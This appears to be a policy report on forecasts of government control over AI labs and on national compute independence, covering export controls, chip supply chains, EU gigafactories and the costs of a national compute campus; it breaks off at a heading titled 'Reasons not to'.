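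Forecasters think control at the level of permission is more likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on earlier questions) when the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds. In both groups, the median forecast was a 50% chance by 2030. The experts also gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034. Forecasters who expected a restriction early pointed to Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos and to the EU's new enforcement powers, while those who expected one late thought voluntary restraint by the labs would make government action unnecessary.

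The survey closed on 10 June, two days before the US government's order against Anthropic. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. On Manifold, *Will more US AI models be subject to US export control directives* (2026) then put the probability of another such action by the end of the year at 52%. *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model*, a tiny market also on Manifold, stood at 40%. It counts only legal orders, so it excludes requests like the one that delayed GPT-5.6.

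### Forecasts that have come due

Most of the questions with known outcomes concern government actions narrower than a takeover. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls* (2025) asked about new, broad controls on AI chips, cloud access or model weights between May and December 2025. The forecasters' consensus was 55% on 9 May, judging by the change recorded in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* (2025) asked about a federal AI law.

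On Metaculus, *Will the US restrict access outside the US to some APIs* (2023) covered foreigners' use of generative AI over the internet, and *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity* (2023) covered a legal cap on the compute a person or company may have. People buying hardware as a precaution have most reason to fear such a cap. *Will the US restrict Chinese AI developers' access to US cloud compute* (will_aldred, 2024) covered rented computing. On Manifold, *What will happen between Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) included the threat to use the Defense Production Act.

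None of the events in the table happened by its deadline.

| Event | Forecast | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| US restricts Chinese developers' cloud access before 2025 | will_aldred's question, final | 1% | 0.0001 |
| Congress funds a Manhattan Project-style AI initiative by 30 June 2025 | Manifold, early 2025 | 8% | 0.006 |
| New broad US export controls, May–December 2025 | RAND Forecasting Initiative, 9 May 2025 | 55% | 0.30 |
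| The same controls | RAND Forecasting Initiative, final | 5% | 0.003 |
| US restricts foreign access to some AI services before 2026 | Metaculus, 48 forecasters | 22% | 0.05 |
| The same restriction | Metaculus, 93 forecasters | 1.9% | 0.0004 |
| US caps the compute of people or companies before 2026 | Metaculus, 38 forecasters | 1% | 0.0001 |
| Federal law regulating AI before 2026 | RAND Forecasting Initiative, December 2025 | 1% | 0.0001 |
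| Defense Production Act used to compel Anthropic by 1 July 2026 | Manifold, March 2026 | 13% | 0.02 |

The latest forecasts on the seven questions have an average score of about 0.004, which is almost perfect, though forecasting 0% every time would have scored even better. The forecasters were right to doubt several dramatic events, but we can't tell from this record whether they would recognise a real takeover coming.

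Timing also makes their scores look better. The forecast on export controls improved from a score of 0.30 to 0.003 largely because the deadline came closer and nothing happened. The Trump administration had also dropped Biden's broad export rule in May 2025, which made a quick replacement less likely. A fair comparison would use forecasts made on the same day.

Metaculus' *Will the US restrict use of generative AI via API before 2026* (2023) split the possible restrictions by severity, with 4% on denying access to some entities, 2% on denying it to up to 99 countries, and 0.1% on denying it to everyone outside the United States while licensing some local use. Washington cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models in June 2026, less than six months after the question's deadline. The forecasters were right that no restriction would come before 2026 but wrong about the form it would take, since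 the order was closest to the option they had considered least likely.

Other results depend on how the question is interpreted. Metaculus' *Will the US enact export controls for some generative AI software* stood at 75% for action before 2026. Biden's rule on model weights took effect in January 2025, but the next administration abandoned it before companies had to comply. If that counts as enacting controls, the forecast scores 0.06, and if not, 0.56. In March 2026, prediction markets gave about a 28% chance that the Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic would survive, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* (2026). There were two designations, however, and the courts have so far struck down one and upheld the other. A workshop that Metaculus ran concluded that "meaningful" US policy action on AI before 2027 was unlikely, but more likely if there was an AI incident. That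 forecast can't be scored because it didn't include a probability.

### Forecasting the share of compute

Deloitte predicts that firms outside the United States and China will "likely" double their share of the world's AI compute by 2030, from 10% to 20%. The 10% figure comes from Oxford Internet Institute research, which found that American and Chinese companies manage the other 90%. Deloitte also expected governments and companies to commit more than $100 billion to sovereign AI compute in 2026.

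A scoreable version would be whether companies headquartered outside the two countries will operate at least 20% of the world's AI compute on 31 December 2030, measured in H100-equivalents by a named tracker. The question specifies headquarters because counting compute by location gives a different answer. For example, Amazon is spending almost €8 billion on a cloud in Germany that EU citizens will run, but an American company will still own it. The question would also need a rule for joint ventures, because South Korea's SK Group and Amazon are building a large data centre together.

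To double their share from 10% to 20% in five years, the outsiders must increase their compute each year by a factor about 18% larger than the American and Chinese companies do. If those companies double their compute in a year, the outsiders must multiply theirs by about 2.35. Epoch AI projects that the large cloud companies will spend $770 billion on capital projects in 2026. If that sum and the newcomers' $100 billion both went entirely into AI hardware that year, the newcomers would get between 11% and 12% of the hardware, enough to keep their share but not to double it. The five largest American owners increased their share during 2024 and 2025.

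A doubling by 2030 therefore looks less likely than not, although large projects in the Gulf or Europe could change that. If "likely" means a probability of 0.7, Deloitte's forecast will score 0.09 if it is right and 0.49 if it is wrong.

### Signs that should change a forecast

How much a sign should change a forecast depends on how much more likely the sign is if government control is coming than if it isn't. Suppose a government that will eventually take control has a 0.6 chance of first requiring security clearances at the labs, and a government that won't has a 0.2 chance of requiring them. The requirement should then raise a forecast of 0.34 to about 0.61. If the deadline passes without one, the forecast should fall to about 0.20. Metaculus' *Will the US government mandate security clearance from the employees* (2025) gave a 40% chance of such a rule for research leaders at OpenAI,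 DeepMind or Anthropic before 2028.

Several other events should raise a forecast of American control:

- Congress gives an agency the power to block a training run or a release, which would matter most for permission.
- Officials punish a lab for refusing a voluntary request, and the lab gives way.
- The full D.C. Circuit leaves the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic in place, which would strengthen the government's hand over how the military uses models.
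- The president signs an order regulating open-source models, which Sentinel reported that the government was considering.

Others should lower it:

- Congress bars the Pentagon from designating a company merely for declining contract terms.
- A lab challenges an export order in court and wins.
- A lab releases a model that officials have called dangerous, and they do nothing.
- The White House accord's deadlines pass at the end of December and January, companies miss them, and nobody in government reacts.

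Speeches and leaked talks deserve much less weight, as the traders who bid up OpenAI's odds may be about to find out.

To track compute, forecasters should look at installed chips and who operates them, because governments can announce a data centre years before it runs. They should also watch for nationalization of the labs. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, more than 60% of the experts said that nationalization could change their estimates of how widely frontier AI capabilities will have spread by 2035.

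## What national compute independence means and who has it

A country's compute is independent to the extent that the country could keep working after a particular outsider refused to help. A country can double its share of the world's AI compute and still lose the use of it on the day a foreign supplier withdraws. A claim of independence therefore has to specify who refuses, what they withhold, which work must continue and for how long. A health ministry that owns its servers and has downloaded its model might keep its hospitals' systems running for years after Nvidia stopped selling it chips, but if it rents the servers from a foreign cloud company, it might lose them within hours of that company cutting off service.

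Independence in this sense can require only modest hardware. Keeping a tax office's model running takes far less than training a rival to the best American models. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that a country needs only enough compute, pooled with others if necessary, to make its dependence reversible. Without that fallback, whoever controls the hardware can ignore the country's rules when they matter most.

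### Sovereignty and independence

Governments usually talk about sovereignty, which is a broader idea than independence. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes data sovereignty, meaning legal authority over personal and government data, from cloud sovereignty, which concerns where a service runs and who can access it. A hospital that keeps its records in Frankfurt under German law has some protection against foreign officials reading them, but it can't process them if its cloud provider closes its account. American companies have sold "sovereign" clouds in Europe since 2020 largely on the promise of local storage, according to Lawfare, while their European clients increasingly worry about a provider cutting off service.

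Having the data centre in the country helps more, because the government can send its own officials there, but they will achieve little if none of the remaining staff can administer the servers.

A national language model also helps, since no foreign lab can withdraw weights that a country already holds. But many national models are adapted from someone else's. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed projects from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found 25 model projects that disclose what they built on, 14 of which used Meta's Llama. The country also needs chips to run the model, and those usually come from abroad.

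### The Oxford census

The best-known attempt to measure national compute independence is *AI compute sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025), from the Oxford Internet Institute. For each country, it examines how much AI compute is on the country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that make the accelerators. It covers nine public cloud providers with about 70% of the global market: three American (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), three Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent), and three much smaller European firms (Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud).

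The researchers counted 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centres, and found accelerators in 132 of them. According to Deloitte, the study found public AI compute in 34 countries, 24 of which had compute suitable for training. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* gives 33 countries, 24 with compute suitable for training and nine with compute suitable only for inference. By either count, most countries had no public AI compute. Brazil was the only country in South America that had any, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

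Far fewer countries count as independent if their data centres must also be domestically owned. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had data centres at home run by their own cloud companies. Most of the accelerators in all these regions came from Nvidia, a US company, so the European countries don't qualify if the chipmaker must be domestic too.

The census counts a region with a few old accelerators the same as one with a hundred thousand new ones. It also covers only compute that the nine companies rent to the public, so it misses national supercomputers, small local providers and the private clusters where some labs train their models.

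*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) weights 775 data-centre projects outside the United States by cost, so that larger projects count for more. American companies operated only 18% of the projects but 48% of their value. Among projects meant for AI, American companies operated 56% of the value and domestic operators 19%. The true domestic share may be higher, because a quarter of the AI value had no identifiable operator. The data end in 2024, before the recent boom.

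CNAS's index covers 185 projects up to June 2026. More than three fifths have a disclosed foreign partner, and four fifths of those have an American one, so American companies are involved in about half of all the projects. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. The share with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31% to 37% since April, which may mean governments are becoming more self-reliant, or only that they are disclosing less.

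### Other suppliers who can refuse

A country could do well on all three of the Oxford questions and still depend on a foreign factory, such as TSMC's in Taiwan. Dale (2025), in *Sovereign AI in 2025*, traces this dependence one step further, to the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind, and American pressure has kept it from selling them to China. If a factory refuses to make chips for a country, the country can still use the chips it has, so the refusal hurts only when the country needs more.

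Withheld software causes trouble sooner. Servers keep running after their maker ends support, but nobody fixes newly discovered flaws in their drivers and management programs. That risk is more urgent now that AI models can break into well-defended networks. Some commercial software also renews its licence online, so the vendor can switch it off.

Cloud companies also run much of their service remotely, so an engineer in Seattle may be able to lock out a customer in Stockholm. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) therefore defines sovereignty as operational control, meaning that local staff can observe the system, make decisions about it and carry them out. It adds that they can do this only within the limits of the local grid, cooling and networks. A country that imports its gas or electricity could own every chip in its data centers and still have to turn most of them off if those imports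 were interrupted.

The lab that owns a model can cut off access to it faster than anyone else can. Anthropic's foreign users lost access in June, and no amount of domestic hardware would have restored it.

The Washington think tank Brookings (2026) adds minerals, networks, data and skilled people to the list, and concludes that almost no country could control everything on it. It recommends "managed interdependence", or choosing which dependencies to accept. This is sensible advice, but to follow it a government has to know how quickly the country would be harmed if each supplier refused to provide what it needs.

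### Four hard cases

In each of these cases a government could reasonably call its compute sovereign.

| Case | Refusal that hurts at once | Within a year | At the next hardware replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Gulf campus with American chips and an American operator | The operator shuts down the service | Suppliers withhold updates and spare parts | Washington refuses a licence for new chips |
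| A European data centre run by an American cloud company | The company locks out its customers | The parent company withholds software updates | The company stops installing new servers |
| A domestic cluster running a Chinese open-weight model | None | Beijing or the lab withholds newer weights | The foreign chipmaker stops selling |
| A country with its own chips but no frontier model | A foreign lab cuts off its model | Foreign toolmakers stop servicing the chip factories | A foreign factory or memory supplier refuses orders |

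A country cut off from new chips could fall behind sooner than the last column may suggest, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Suppose a country buys 1% of one quarter's supply and can never buy again. Three years later, after four doublings, its cluster will equal about 0.06% of what is by then a quarter's supply. The cluster will still do everything it did on the first day, which is enough for a tax office, but a lab trying to compete will need more.

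Abu Dhabi's sovereign AI cloud resembles the first case. A government department owns it, the American company Oracle operates it, and it has more than 4,000 Nvidia accelerators. An export licence can set conditions on who uses the chips after they arrive. If the US government withdrew its permission, the chips would still work, but Oracle would have to leave. Emirati engineers might be able to keep the machines running, at the risk of losing every later shipment. That threat is greater for a country that plans to expand quickly, and Nvidia's preliminary agreement with the United Arab Emirates was for 500,000 chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42.

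Such a country cannot simply buy from China either. Dale recounts that in May 2025 Malaysia announced that Huawei's servers would power its national AI system, then quickly retracted the plan under American pressure. A foreign power is much harder to defy when it can block other suppliers as well as withhold its own goods.

In the European case, two governments have a legal claim on the same building. The host country has authority over its territory, and the United States has authority over American companies wherever they operate. Richardson and colleagues point out that control also depends on whether the company obeys and who can force it to. Earlier sovereign clouds promised staff based in Europe, while Amazon's new German cloud is meant to have EU citizens in charge. They might obey a German court before an order from Amazon's headquarters in Seattle, but they would still be running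 Amazon's software. Customers can hold their own encryption keys, which S&P Global calls crucial to sovereignty. This stops the operator from reading the data, but the operator could still shut off the servers.

The European Union could instead keep American providers out of sensitive work. Barczentewicz (2026), in *Build AI, Don't Block Access*, calls this kind of policy a trap, because the gap between frontier systems and the next-best alternatives is widening. The Tony Blair Institute warns that countries that fail to adopt AI at scale may lose some of their sovereignty to those that do. A rule that shuts out the best models is meant to protect against losing access to them, but it causes part of that loss even in normal times. It makes more sense for the few services that must keep running during a dispute with the United States than for a whole economy.

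The cluster with the Chinese model is in the best position of the four in the short term. The government already has the weights and its own staff run the servers, so Beijing cannot switch the model off. Chatham House, a London think tank, considers foreign open models significantly better for middle powers than foreign proprietary ones, though still a possible source of dependence. Under China's proposed export licences, for example, officials could stop approving new releases. The country would then have an ageing model, but it could switch to an American or French one. Its chips are a bigger worry if they come from Nvidia. A complete cut-off would require both Washington and Beijing to act, and they seldom want to punish the same country.

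South Korea comes closest to the fourth case. It has accelerator designers and chip factories, and two of its companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the world's fast memory. The group that built A.X K1, one of the country's national models, included the Korean chip designer Rebellions, but it trained the model on up to 1,536 Nvidia chips for about 73 days. The training took roughly 2 × 10^24 operations (33 billion active parameters, 10 trillion tokens, six operations for each), about a tenth as many as the largest Chinese runs. Koreans could fall back on A.X K1 if American labs cut them off, but they would immediately notice that it was weaker.

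South Korea could also retaliate by withholding memory chips, and the Netherlands has similar leverage through ASML. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a project that writes scenarios about Europe's future, argues that owning a good share of compute would also give Europe leverage, because others would hesitate to cut it off. Such leverage makes a cutoff less likely, but it doesn't keep a hospital's model running if one happens anyway.

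### Shares of the world's compute

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data to estimate where AI chips have gone since 2022. It estimates that 72% of the computing power ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Comparing these shares with the Oxford census shows that a count of regions can be very misleading.

| | Share of AI compute | Cloud regions with accelerators |
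|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 26 |
| China | About 10% | 22 |
| Europe | Roughly 5% (Europe 2031's estimate) | 27 (EU only) |
| Everyone else | Roughly 13% | 57 |

The American lead is also growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that summarises the same research, reports that the United States received 60–63% of new AI compute each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

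China's share of the world's AI compute depends heavily on how it is measured. China received 18% of the world's AI chips by number. Europe 2031 puts its share of AI compute at 11.5% measured by electricity use but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips do less work per watt. Electricity use therefore overstates what China's labs can train, though it is a reasonable measure for planning a grid.

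These shares describe where chips went, but not necessarily who owns or uses them, or whether they are running. Smuggling distorts the shares further. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute.

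Chinese companies also rent American chips in other countries, which is generally legal. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that such rentals will provide about 24% of China's compute by the end of 2026 and 31% by the end of 2027, according to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total compute, including smuggled and rented chips, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, though this figure is reliable only to within a factor of ten. OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

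Dale calls China arguably the only country with full AI sovereignty, because it has domestic companies at every stage from lithography to models. But those companies don't necessarily produce enough to meet China's needs. If the US persuaded other countries to close their data centres to Chinese customers, China would immediately lose about a quarter of its compute. The chips already in China would keep working, but replacing them would be hard. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. China could probably keep its current AI services running, but its labs would fall further behind.

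The United States is better placed, though CNAS thinks that even it can't control everything frontier AI needs. The country has the leading labs, chip designers and cloud companies, so few refusals to supply it could hurt it immediately. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the supply of semiconductors. The main American weakness is dependence on chip factories in Taiwan. If they stopped, American labs would still have by far the world's largest stock of working accelerators but could add very little to it.

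## Whether a nation can build independent compute

A country that wanted to replace every foreign supplier would have to overcome seven bottlenecks. For the chip-making steps, the table gives estimates for China, which is trying hardest to do this.

| Bottleneck | Main suppliers | How long a substitute would take |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | About a decade, perhaps more |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), with Samsung (South Korea) behind it | Beyond 2030 |
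| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Small volumes in 2027, large ones by about 2030 |
| Accelerator design and software | Nvidia, AMD and Google (United States) | Huawei is three to four years behind |
| Power | Mostly each country's own grid | A few years for new plants and lines |
| Capital | American investors and technology companies, Gulf funds | Almost none for a rich state |
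| Staff | Labs and universities, mostly American and Chinese | Months to hire, many years to train |

### From lithography to staff

The most advanced lithography machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Each costs $200 million to $300 million, and ASML makes only about 70 a year, according to The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*. An older kind, the immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machine, focuses its light through water. It can make 7-nanometre-class chips (a smaller number means a newer process with denser circuits) if the factory exposes the same layer of the chip several times, which costs more and spoils more chips. ASML has almost the whole market for immersion DUV machines too.

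*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) uses ASML's history to estimate that Chinese factories will make 7-nanometre chips in quantity on Chinese immersion machines around 2035, and will use Chinese EUV machines in quantity between 2037 and 2039. These dates are rough because ASML is the only company to extrapolate from. Chinese engineers can skip ASML's dead ends and hire its former staff. AI, which has improved a good deal since the forecast came out in June, could also speed up the software and simulation work, but engineers still have to test each change on real wafers, the discs of silicon from which factories cut chips.

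Factories also need years of practice with the machines. TSMC began making 7-nanometre chips in 2018 and now makes 2-nanometre ones. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as TSMC fits using its process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips, according to Epoch AI.

Manufacturers build high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory beside the processor, by stacking memory chips. One bad layer can ruin a stack, so a new manufacturer throws away much of what it makes.

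Many companies can design an accelerator, but Nvidia has a large advantage in CUDA, the software that programmers use to run models on its chips. Frontier labs have spent years finding bugs in CUDA for Nvidia to fix. A new chipmaker needs demanding customers to do the same for its software, and those customers usually prefer Nvidia.

Energy, capital and people are easier to find outside the United States and China. Chatham House thinks energy may give middle powers their best leverage, since it could become the main limit on AI by 2030, even in the United States. But capital is unevenly spread. Private investors put $109.1 billion into American AI companies in 2024, $9.3 billion into Chinese ones and $4.5 billion into British ones. Staff can leave the country, or a foreign company can buy their employer, as Google did in 2014 when it paid around $500 million for Britain's DeepMind.

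### How far China has got

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output for the year would amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, against Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's total is half of what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025.

Huawei still depends on foreign memory. Epoch AI estimates that about 510,000 of the 1.5 million accelerators use foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and 240,000 use Chinese HBM. The other 750,000 use slower memory, which makes them less suitable for generating answers during inference. The 240,000 figure may be too high, because Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) found that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. Only 20–30% of the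 newest HBM stacks from CXMT, China's largest memory maker, are usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix.

Scarce memory has also made Chinese accelerators expensive. Epoch AI assumed that Huawei's best model, the Ascend 950DT, would cost about $20,000. At that price, Nvidia's B300 would offer 3.4 times as much computing per dollar. But Huawei has since raised the price to over $37,000, according to CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ за два месяца* (2026), which cites Reuters. The B300 therefore offers more than six times as much computing per dollar.

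Liang Wenfeng, who founded Huawei's customer DeepSeek, is more optimistic. He told investors that Chinese accelerators were only two years behind American ones and that the only problem was making enough of them, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增* (2026). He expected the shortage to ease considerably in about five years. Chinese chipmakers plan to raise their output of advanced wafers from about 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that Huawei has also brought forward its next model, the Ascend 960DT, by nine months to early 2027. A faster design schedule won't help much if Huawei can't get the memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Chinese memory production grew eighteenfold by the end of 2030, Huawei would make at most 18% as much compute that year as Nvidia is likely to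 make in 2028.

China is closer to independence in running models than in training them. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's chips, with help from Huawei's engineers, but couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia's chips. In April 2026 it released V4, which it had adapted to run on Huawei's hardware, and demand for Huawei's chips surged. For training, leading Chinese labs apparently still want American chips. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue found four of them, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow to be sold to China.

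The factories that make Huawei's chips use foreign machines as well. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. A state-owned company in Shanghai has begun making immersion machines and plans to make five this year and about 20 next year, but some critical parts come from Japan, according to bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*. ASML expects to deliver about 130 immersion machines in 2026.

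China has prototypes for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography but has not made working chips with them. In October the start-up Langdao Silex presented an EUV light source, one component of an EUV machine, and promised a commercial version in three to five years. The South Korean EUV specialist Ahn Jin-ho suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless (quoted in Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*).

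### What American export controls have done

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) since December 2024. In January 2026 it relaxed the rules for two older accelerators, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Officials now review applications to export them case by case instead of presuming refusal. The US government takes 25% of the revenue, and a company may ship to China at most half as many units of each chip as it ships to American customers, according to the Federal Register.

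Few of these chips reached China at first. The Commerce Department approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million that companies asked for between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. In July an official told Congress that very few had shipped. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s to China in the three months to October, but has since stopped all shipments, including approved ones (Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*).

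Beijing caused part of China's chip shortage by choice. Chinese regulators privately told companies to stop buying from Nvidia, and Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang reportedly called big AI companies traitors for refusing Chinese chips. But this pressure also gave Huawei the demanding customers that its software needs.

On 16 November the United States restricted Chinese companies' rental of American AI chips abroad. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced American chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or certain other countries. The limit is roughly equivalent to 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule came days after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia amid a scandal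 over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of helping to divert Nvidia's chips to China.

This matters to every country that buys American chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre may need the US government's permission to take on a new Chinese customer, even if its chips arrived long before.

The controls have limited China's AI compute, which the research firm Bernstein puts at 14% of America's in 2025. They have done less to hold back China's models, which trail America's by only months. Congress is considering a harsher measure, the MATCH Act, which would stop ASML from selling to or working with five leading Chinese chip companies. The ban would also cover repairs and technical help for immersion machines already in China, so it could reduce current production as well as future growth.

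### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union wants enough compute on its own territory to train and run advanced models, but plans to buy the chips from abroad. On 30 July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven "AI gigafactories", which would add to 19 smaller AI factories. It hopes €10 billion of public money will attract at least €20 billion from private investors. The combined €30 billion is about 4% of what the big cloud companies will spend on capital projects in 2026.

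The EU would provide half of the public money and the participating countries the other half. In the first phase, four projects could each get up to €100 million from the EU and three could each get up to €200 million, for a total of up to €1 billion. Much larger grants depend on a second phase, in which the projects would have to expand. Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that only about €1 billion was committed.

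The EU had not chosen any sites for its AI gigafactories by early December. An informal call in 2025 drew 77 proposals, with possible sites in ten countries including Germany, France, Poland and Spain, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. Formal bidding closed on 12 November. According to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*, the EU plans to make decisions by early 2027, with construction starting that year and operations within 18 months of signing. The first gigafactory may therefore not open until the second half of 2028. Nvidia expects to be two chip generations beyond the B300 by then.

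The European Commission has signed letters of intent with three American chip companies, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. It hopes that steady demand from the gigafactories will eventually support European chip designers. If everything goes to plan, the gigafactories will protect Europe if a foreign cloud company closes its account, but not if the US government blocks the sale of replacement chips.

### Abu Dhabi and Singapore

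Abu Dhabi has cheap energy and a government willing to spend quickly. Its largest project is Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. Chatham House expected it to become the world's largest data centre but stressed that it depends on partnerships with the US, Nvidia and OpenAI. The Emirates will get income, influence and priority access to chips. A serious dispute with Washington could put all of that at risk, as it could Abu Dhabi's government cloud, which Oracle runs.

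Singapore has little land and no cheap fuel. It has concentrated on training people and on using AI in particular fields, such as finance and urban planning, and it works with Amazon's cloud business. This costs far less, but Singapore is still subject to the November rule, which requires licences for advanced chips sent there and to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt. An American-owned data centre in Singapore may therefore get chips more easily than a Singaporean-owned one, which gives the country a reason to rely even more on American operators.

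### What a 100-megawatt campus would cost

A data center campus that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 gigawatt-hours (100 megawatts × 8,760 hours). That is just under 1% of the electricity used by a country that consumes 100 terawatt-hours a year.

Suppose the government fills the campus with Nvidia's B300s and replaces all the computing hardware every five years. If each B300 needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling, the campus can run 50,000 of them. Epoch AI puts the price of a B300 at roughly $40,000. The other prices in the table are round-number assumptions.

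| Item | Cost to build | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 accelerators at $40,000 | $2.0 billion | $400 million |
| Servers, networking and storage | $1.0 billion | $200 million |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment, lasting 20 years | $1.2 billion | $60 million |
| Electricity at $80 per megawatt-hour | | $70 million |
| Staff and repairs | | $100 million |
| Interest at 5% on half the capital | | $105 million |
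| Total | $4.2 billion | $935 million |

The total is plausible, since the EU's €30 billion comes to about €4.3 billion per gigafactory. For a country with a GDP of $600 billion, the yearly cost would be about 0.16% of GDP. If that country spent 2% of GDP on defence, its defence budget would be about thirteen times as large.

A B300 has about 3.4 times the computing power of an H100, so the campus would have the equivalent of about 170,000 H100s, a tenth of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The largest frontier campuses draw around a gigawatt. A campus that size would cost $42 billion to build and 1.6% of GDP every year, and the labs would keep expanding.

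The campus could still train a respectable model. If each accelerator sustained 10^15 operations per second, well below its rated speed, the campus could match the compute of the largest Chinese training runs (about 2 × 10^25 operations) in under five days. Chinese labs used far more compute than that on experiments before those runs, and they had researchers who knew which experiments to try. A mid-sized country that can afford the hardware would probably find such researchers harder to get than the hardware.

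### Reasons to build

The best reason for a nation to build its own compute is continuity of access to AI. On 12 June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to shut off Claude Fable 5, which showed foreign governments how quickly they could lose a model. The EU had only just gained access to the related Mythos model after weeks of talks. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said the shutdown confirmed Europe's need for technological sovereignty (ChannelNews, *Claude Fable 5 désactivé*). The British MP Tom Tugendhat said that sovereignty now depended more on code than on guns. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also raised technological sovereignty and pointed to the government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips (am.ee, *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, 2026). In India, the software entrepreneur Sridhar Vembu said globalisation was dead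 and called for sovereign AI (ABP Live, *Claude-Maker Anthropic Suspends Mythos 5, Fable 5 Access for Foreign Nationals*).

These reactions are better evidence of alarm than of a change in policy. The Commission opened bidding for the gigafactories seven weeks after the shutdown, but it had announced them long before, in February 2025. The shutdown was also fairly mild. Customers could still use Anthropic's older Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 came back within three weeks. A national campus could not have run Fable 5, but if Washington had cut off every American model, a country with its own campus could have moved its work to an open-weight model.

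A fallback also gives a government some bargaining power, because it can more easily refuse a foreign supplier's terms if its tax office would keep running without that supplier. A modest amount of compute is enough for this, but making other countries afraid to lose access to the government's own compute would take far more than 100 megawatts.

Armed forces have a further reason to want their own compute, because a foreign supplier might read their requests, forbid certain uses or withdraw during a war. The Pentagon quarrelled with Anthropic over restrictions on use, even though Anthropic is subject to American law. A smaller country's defence ministry would have even less influence over an American lab, but it could avoid such disputes by running an open-weight model on its own machines.

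The benefits to local industry are more doubtful. A campus gives work to builders, electricians and engineers, and researchers may stay if they have good hardware to use. But in the example, nearly half the construction cost goes to imported accelerators, and most of that money will be spent abroad again every five years.

### Reasons not to

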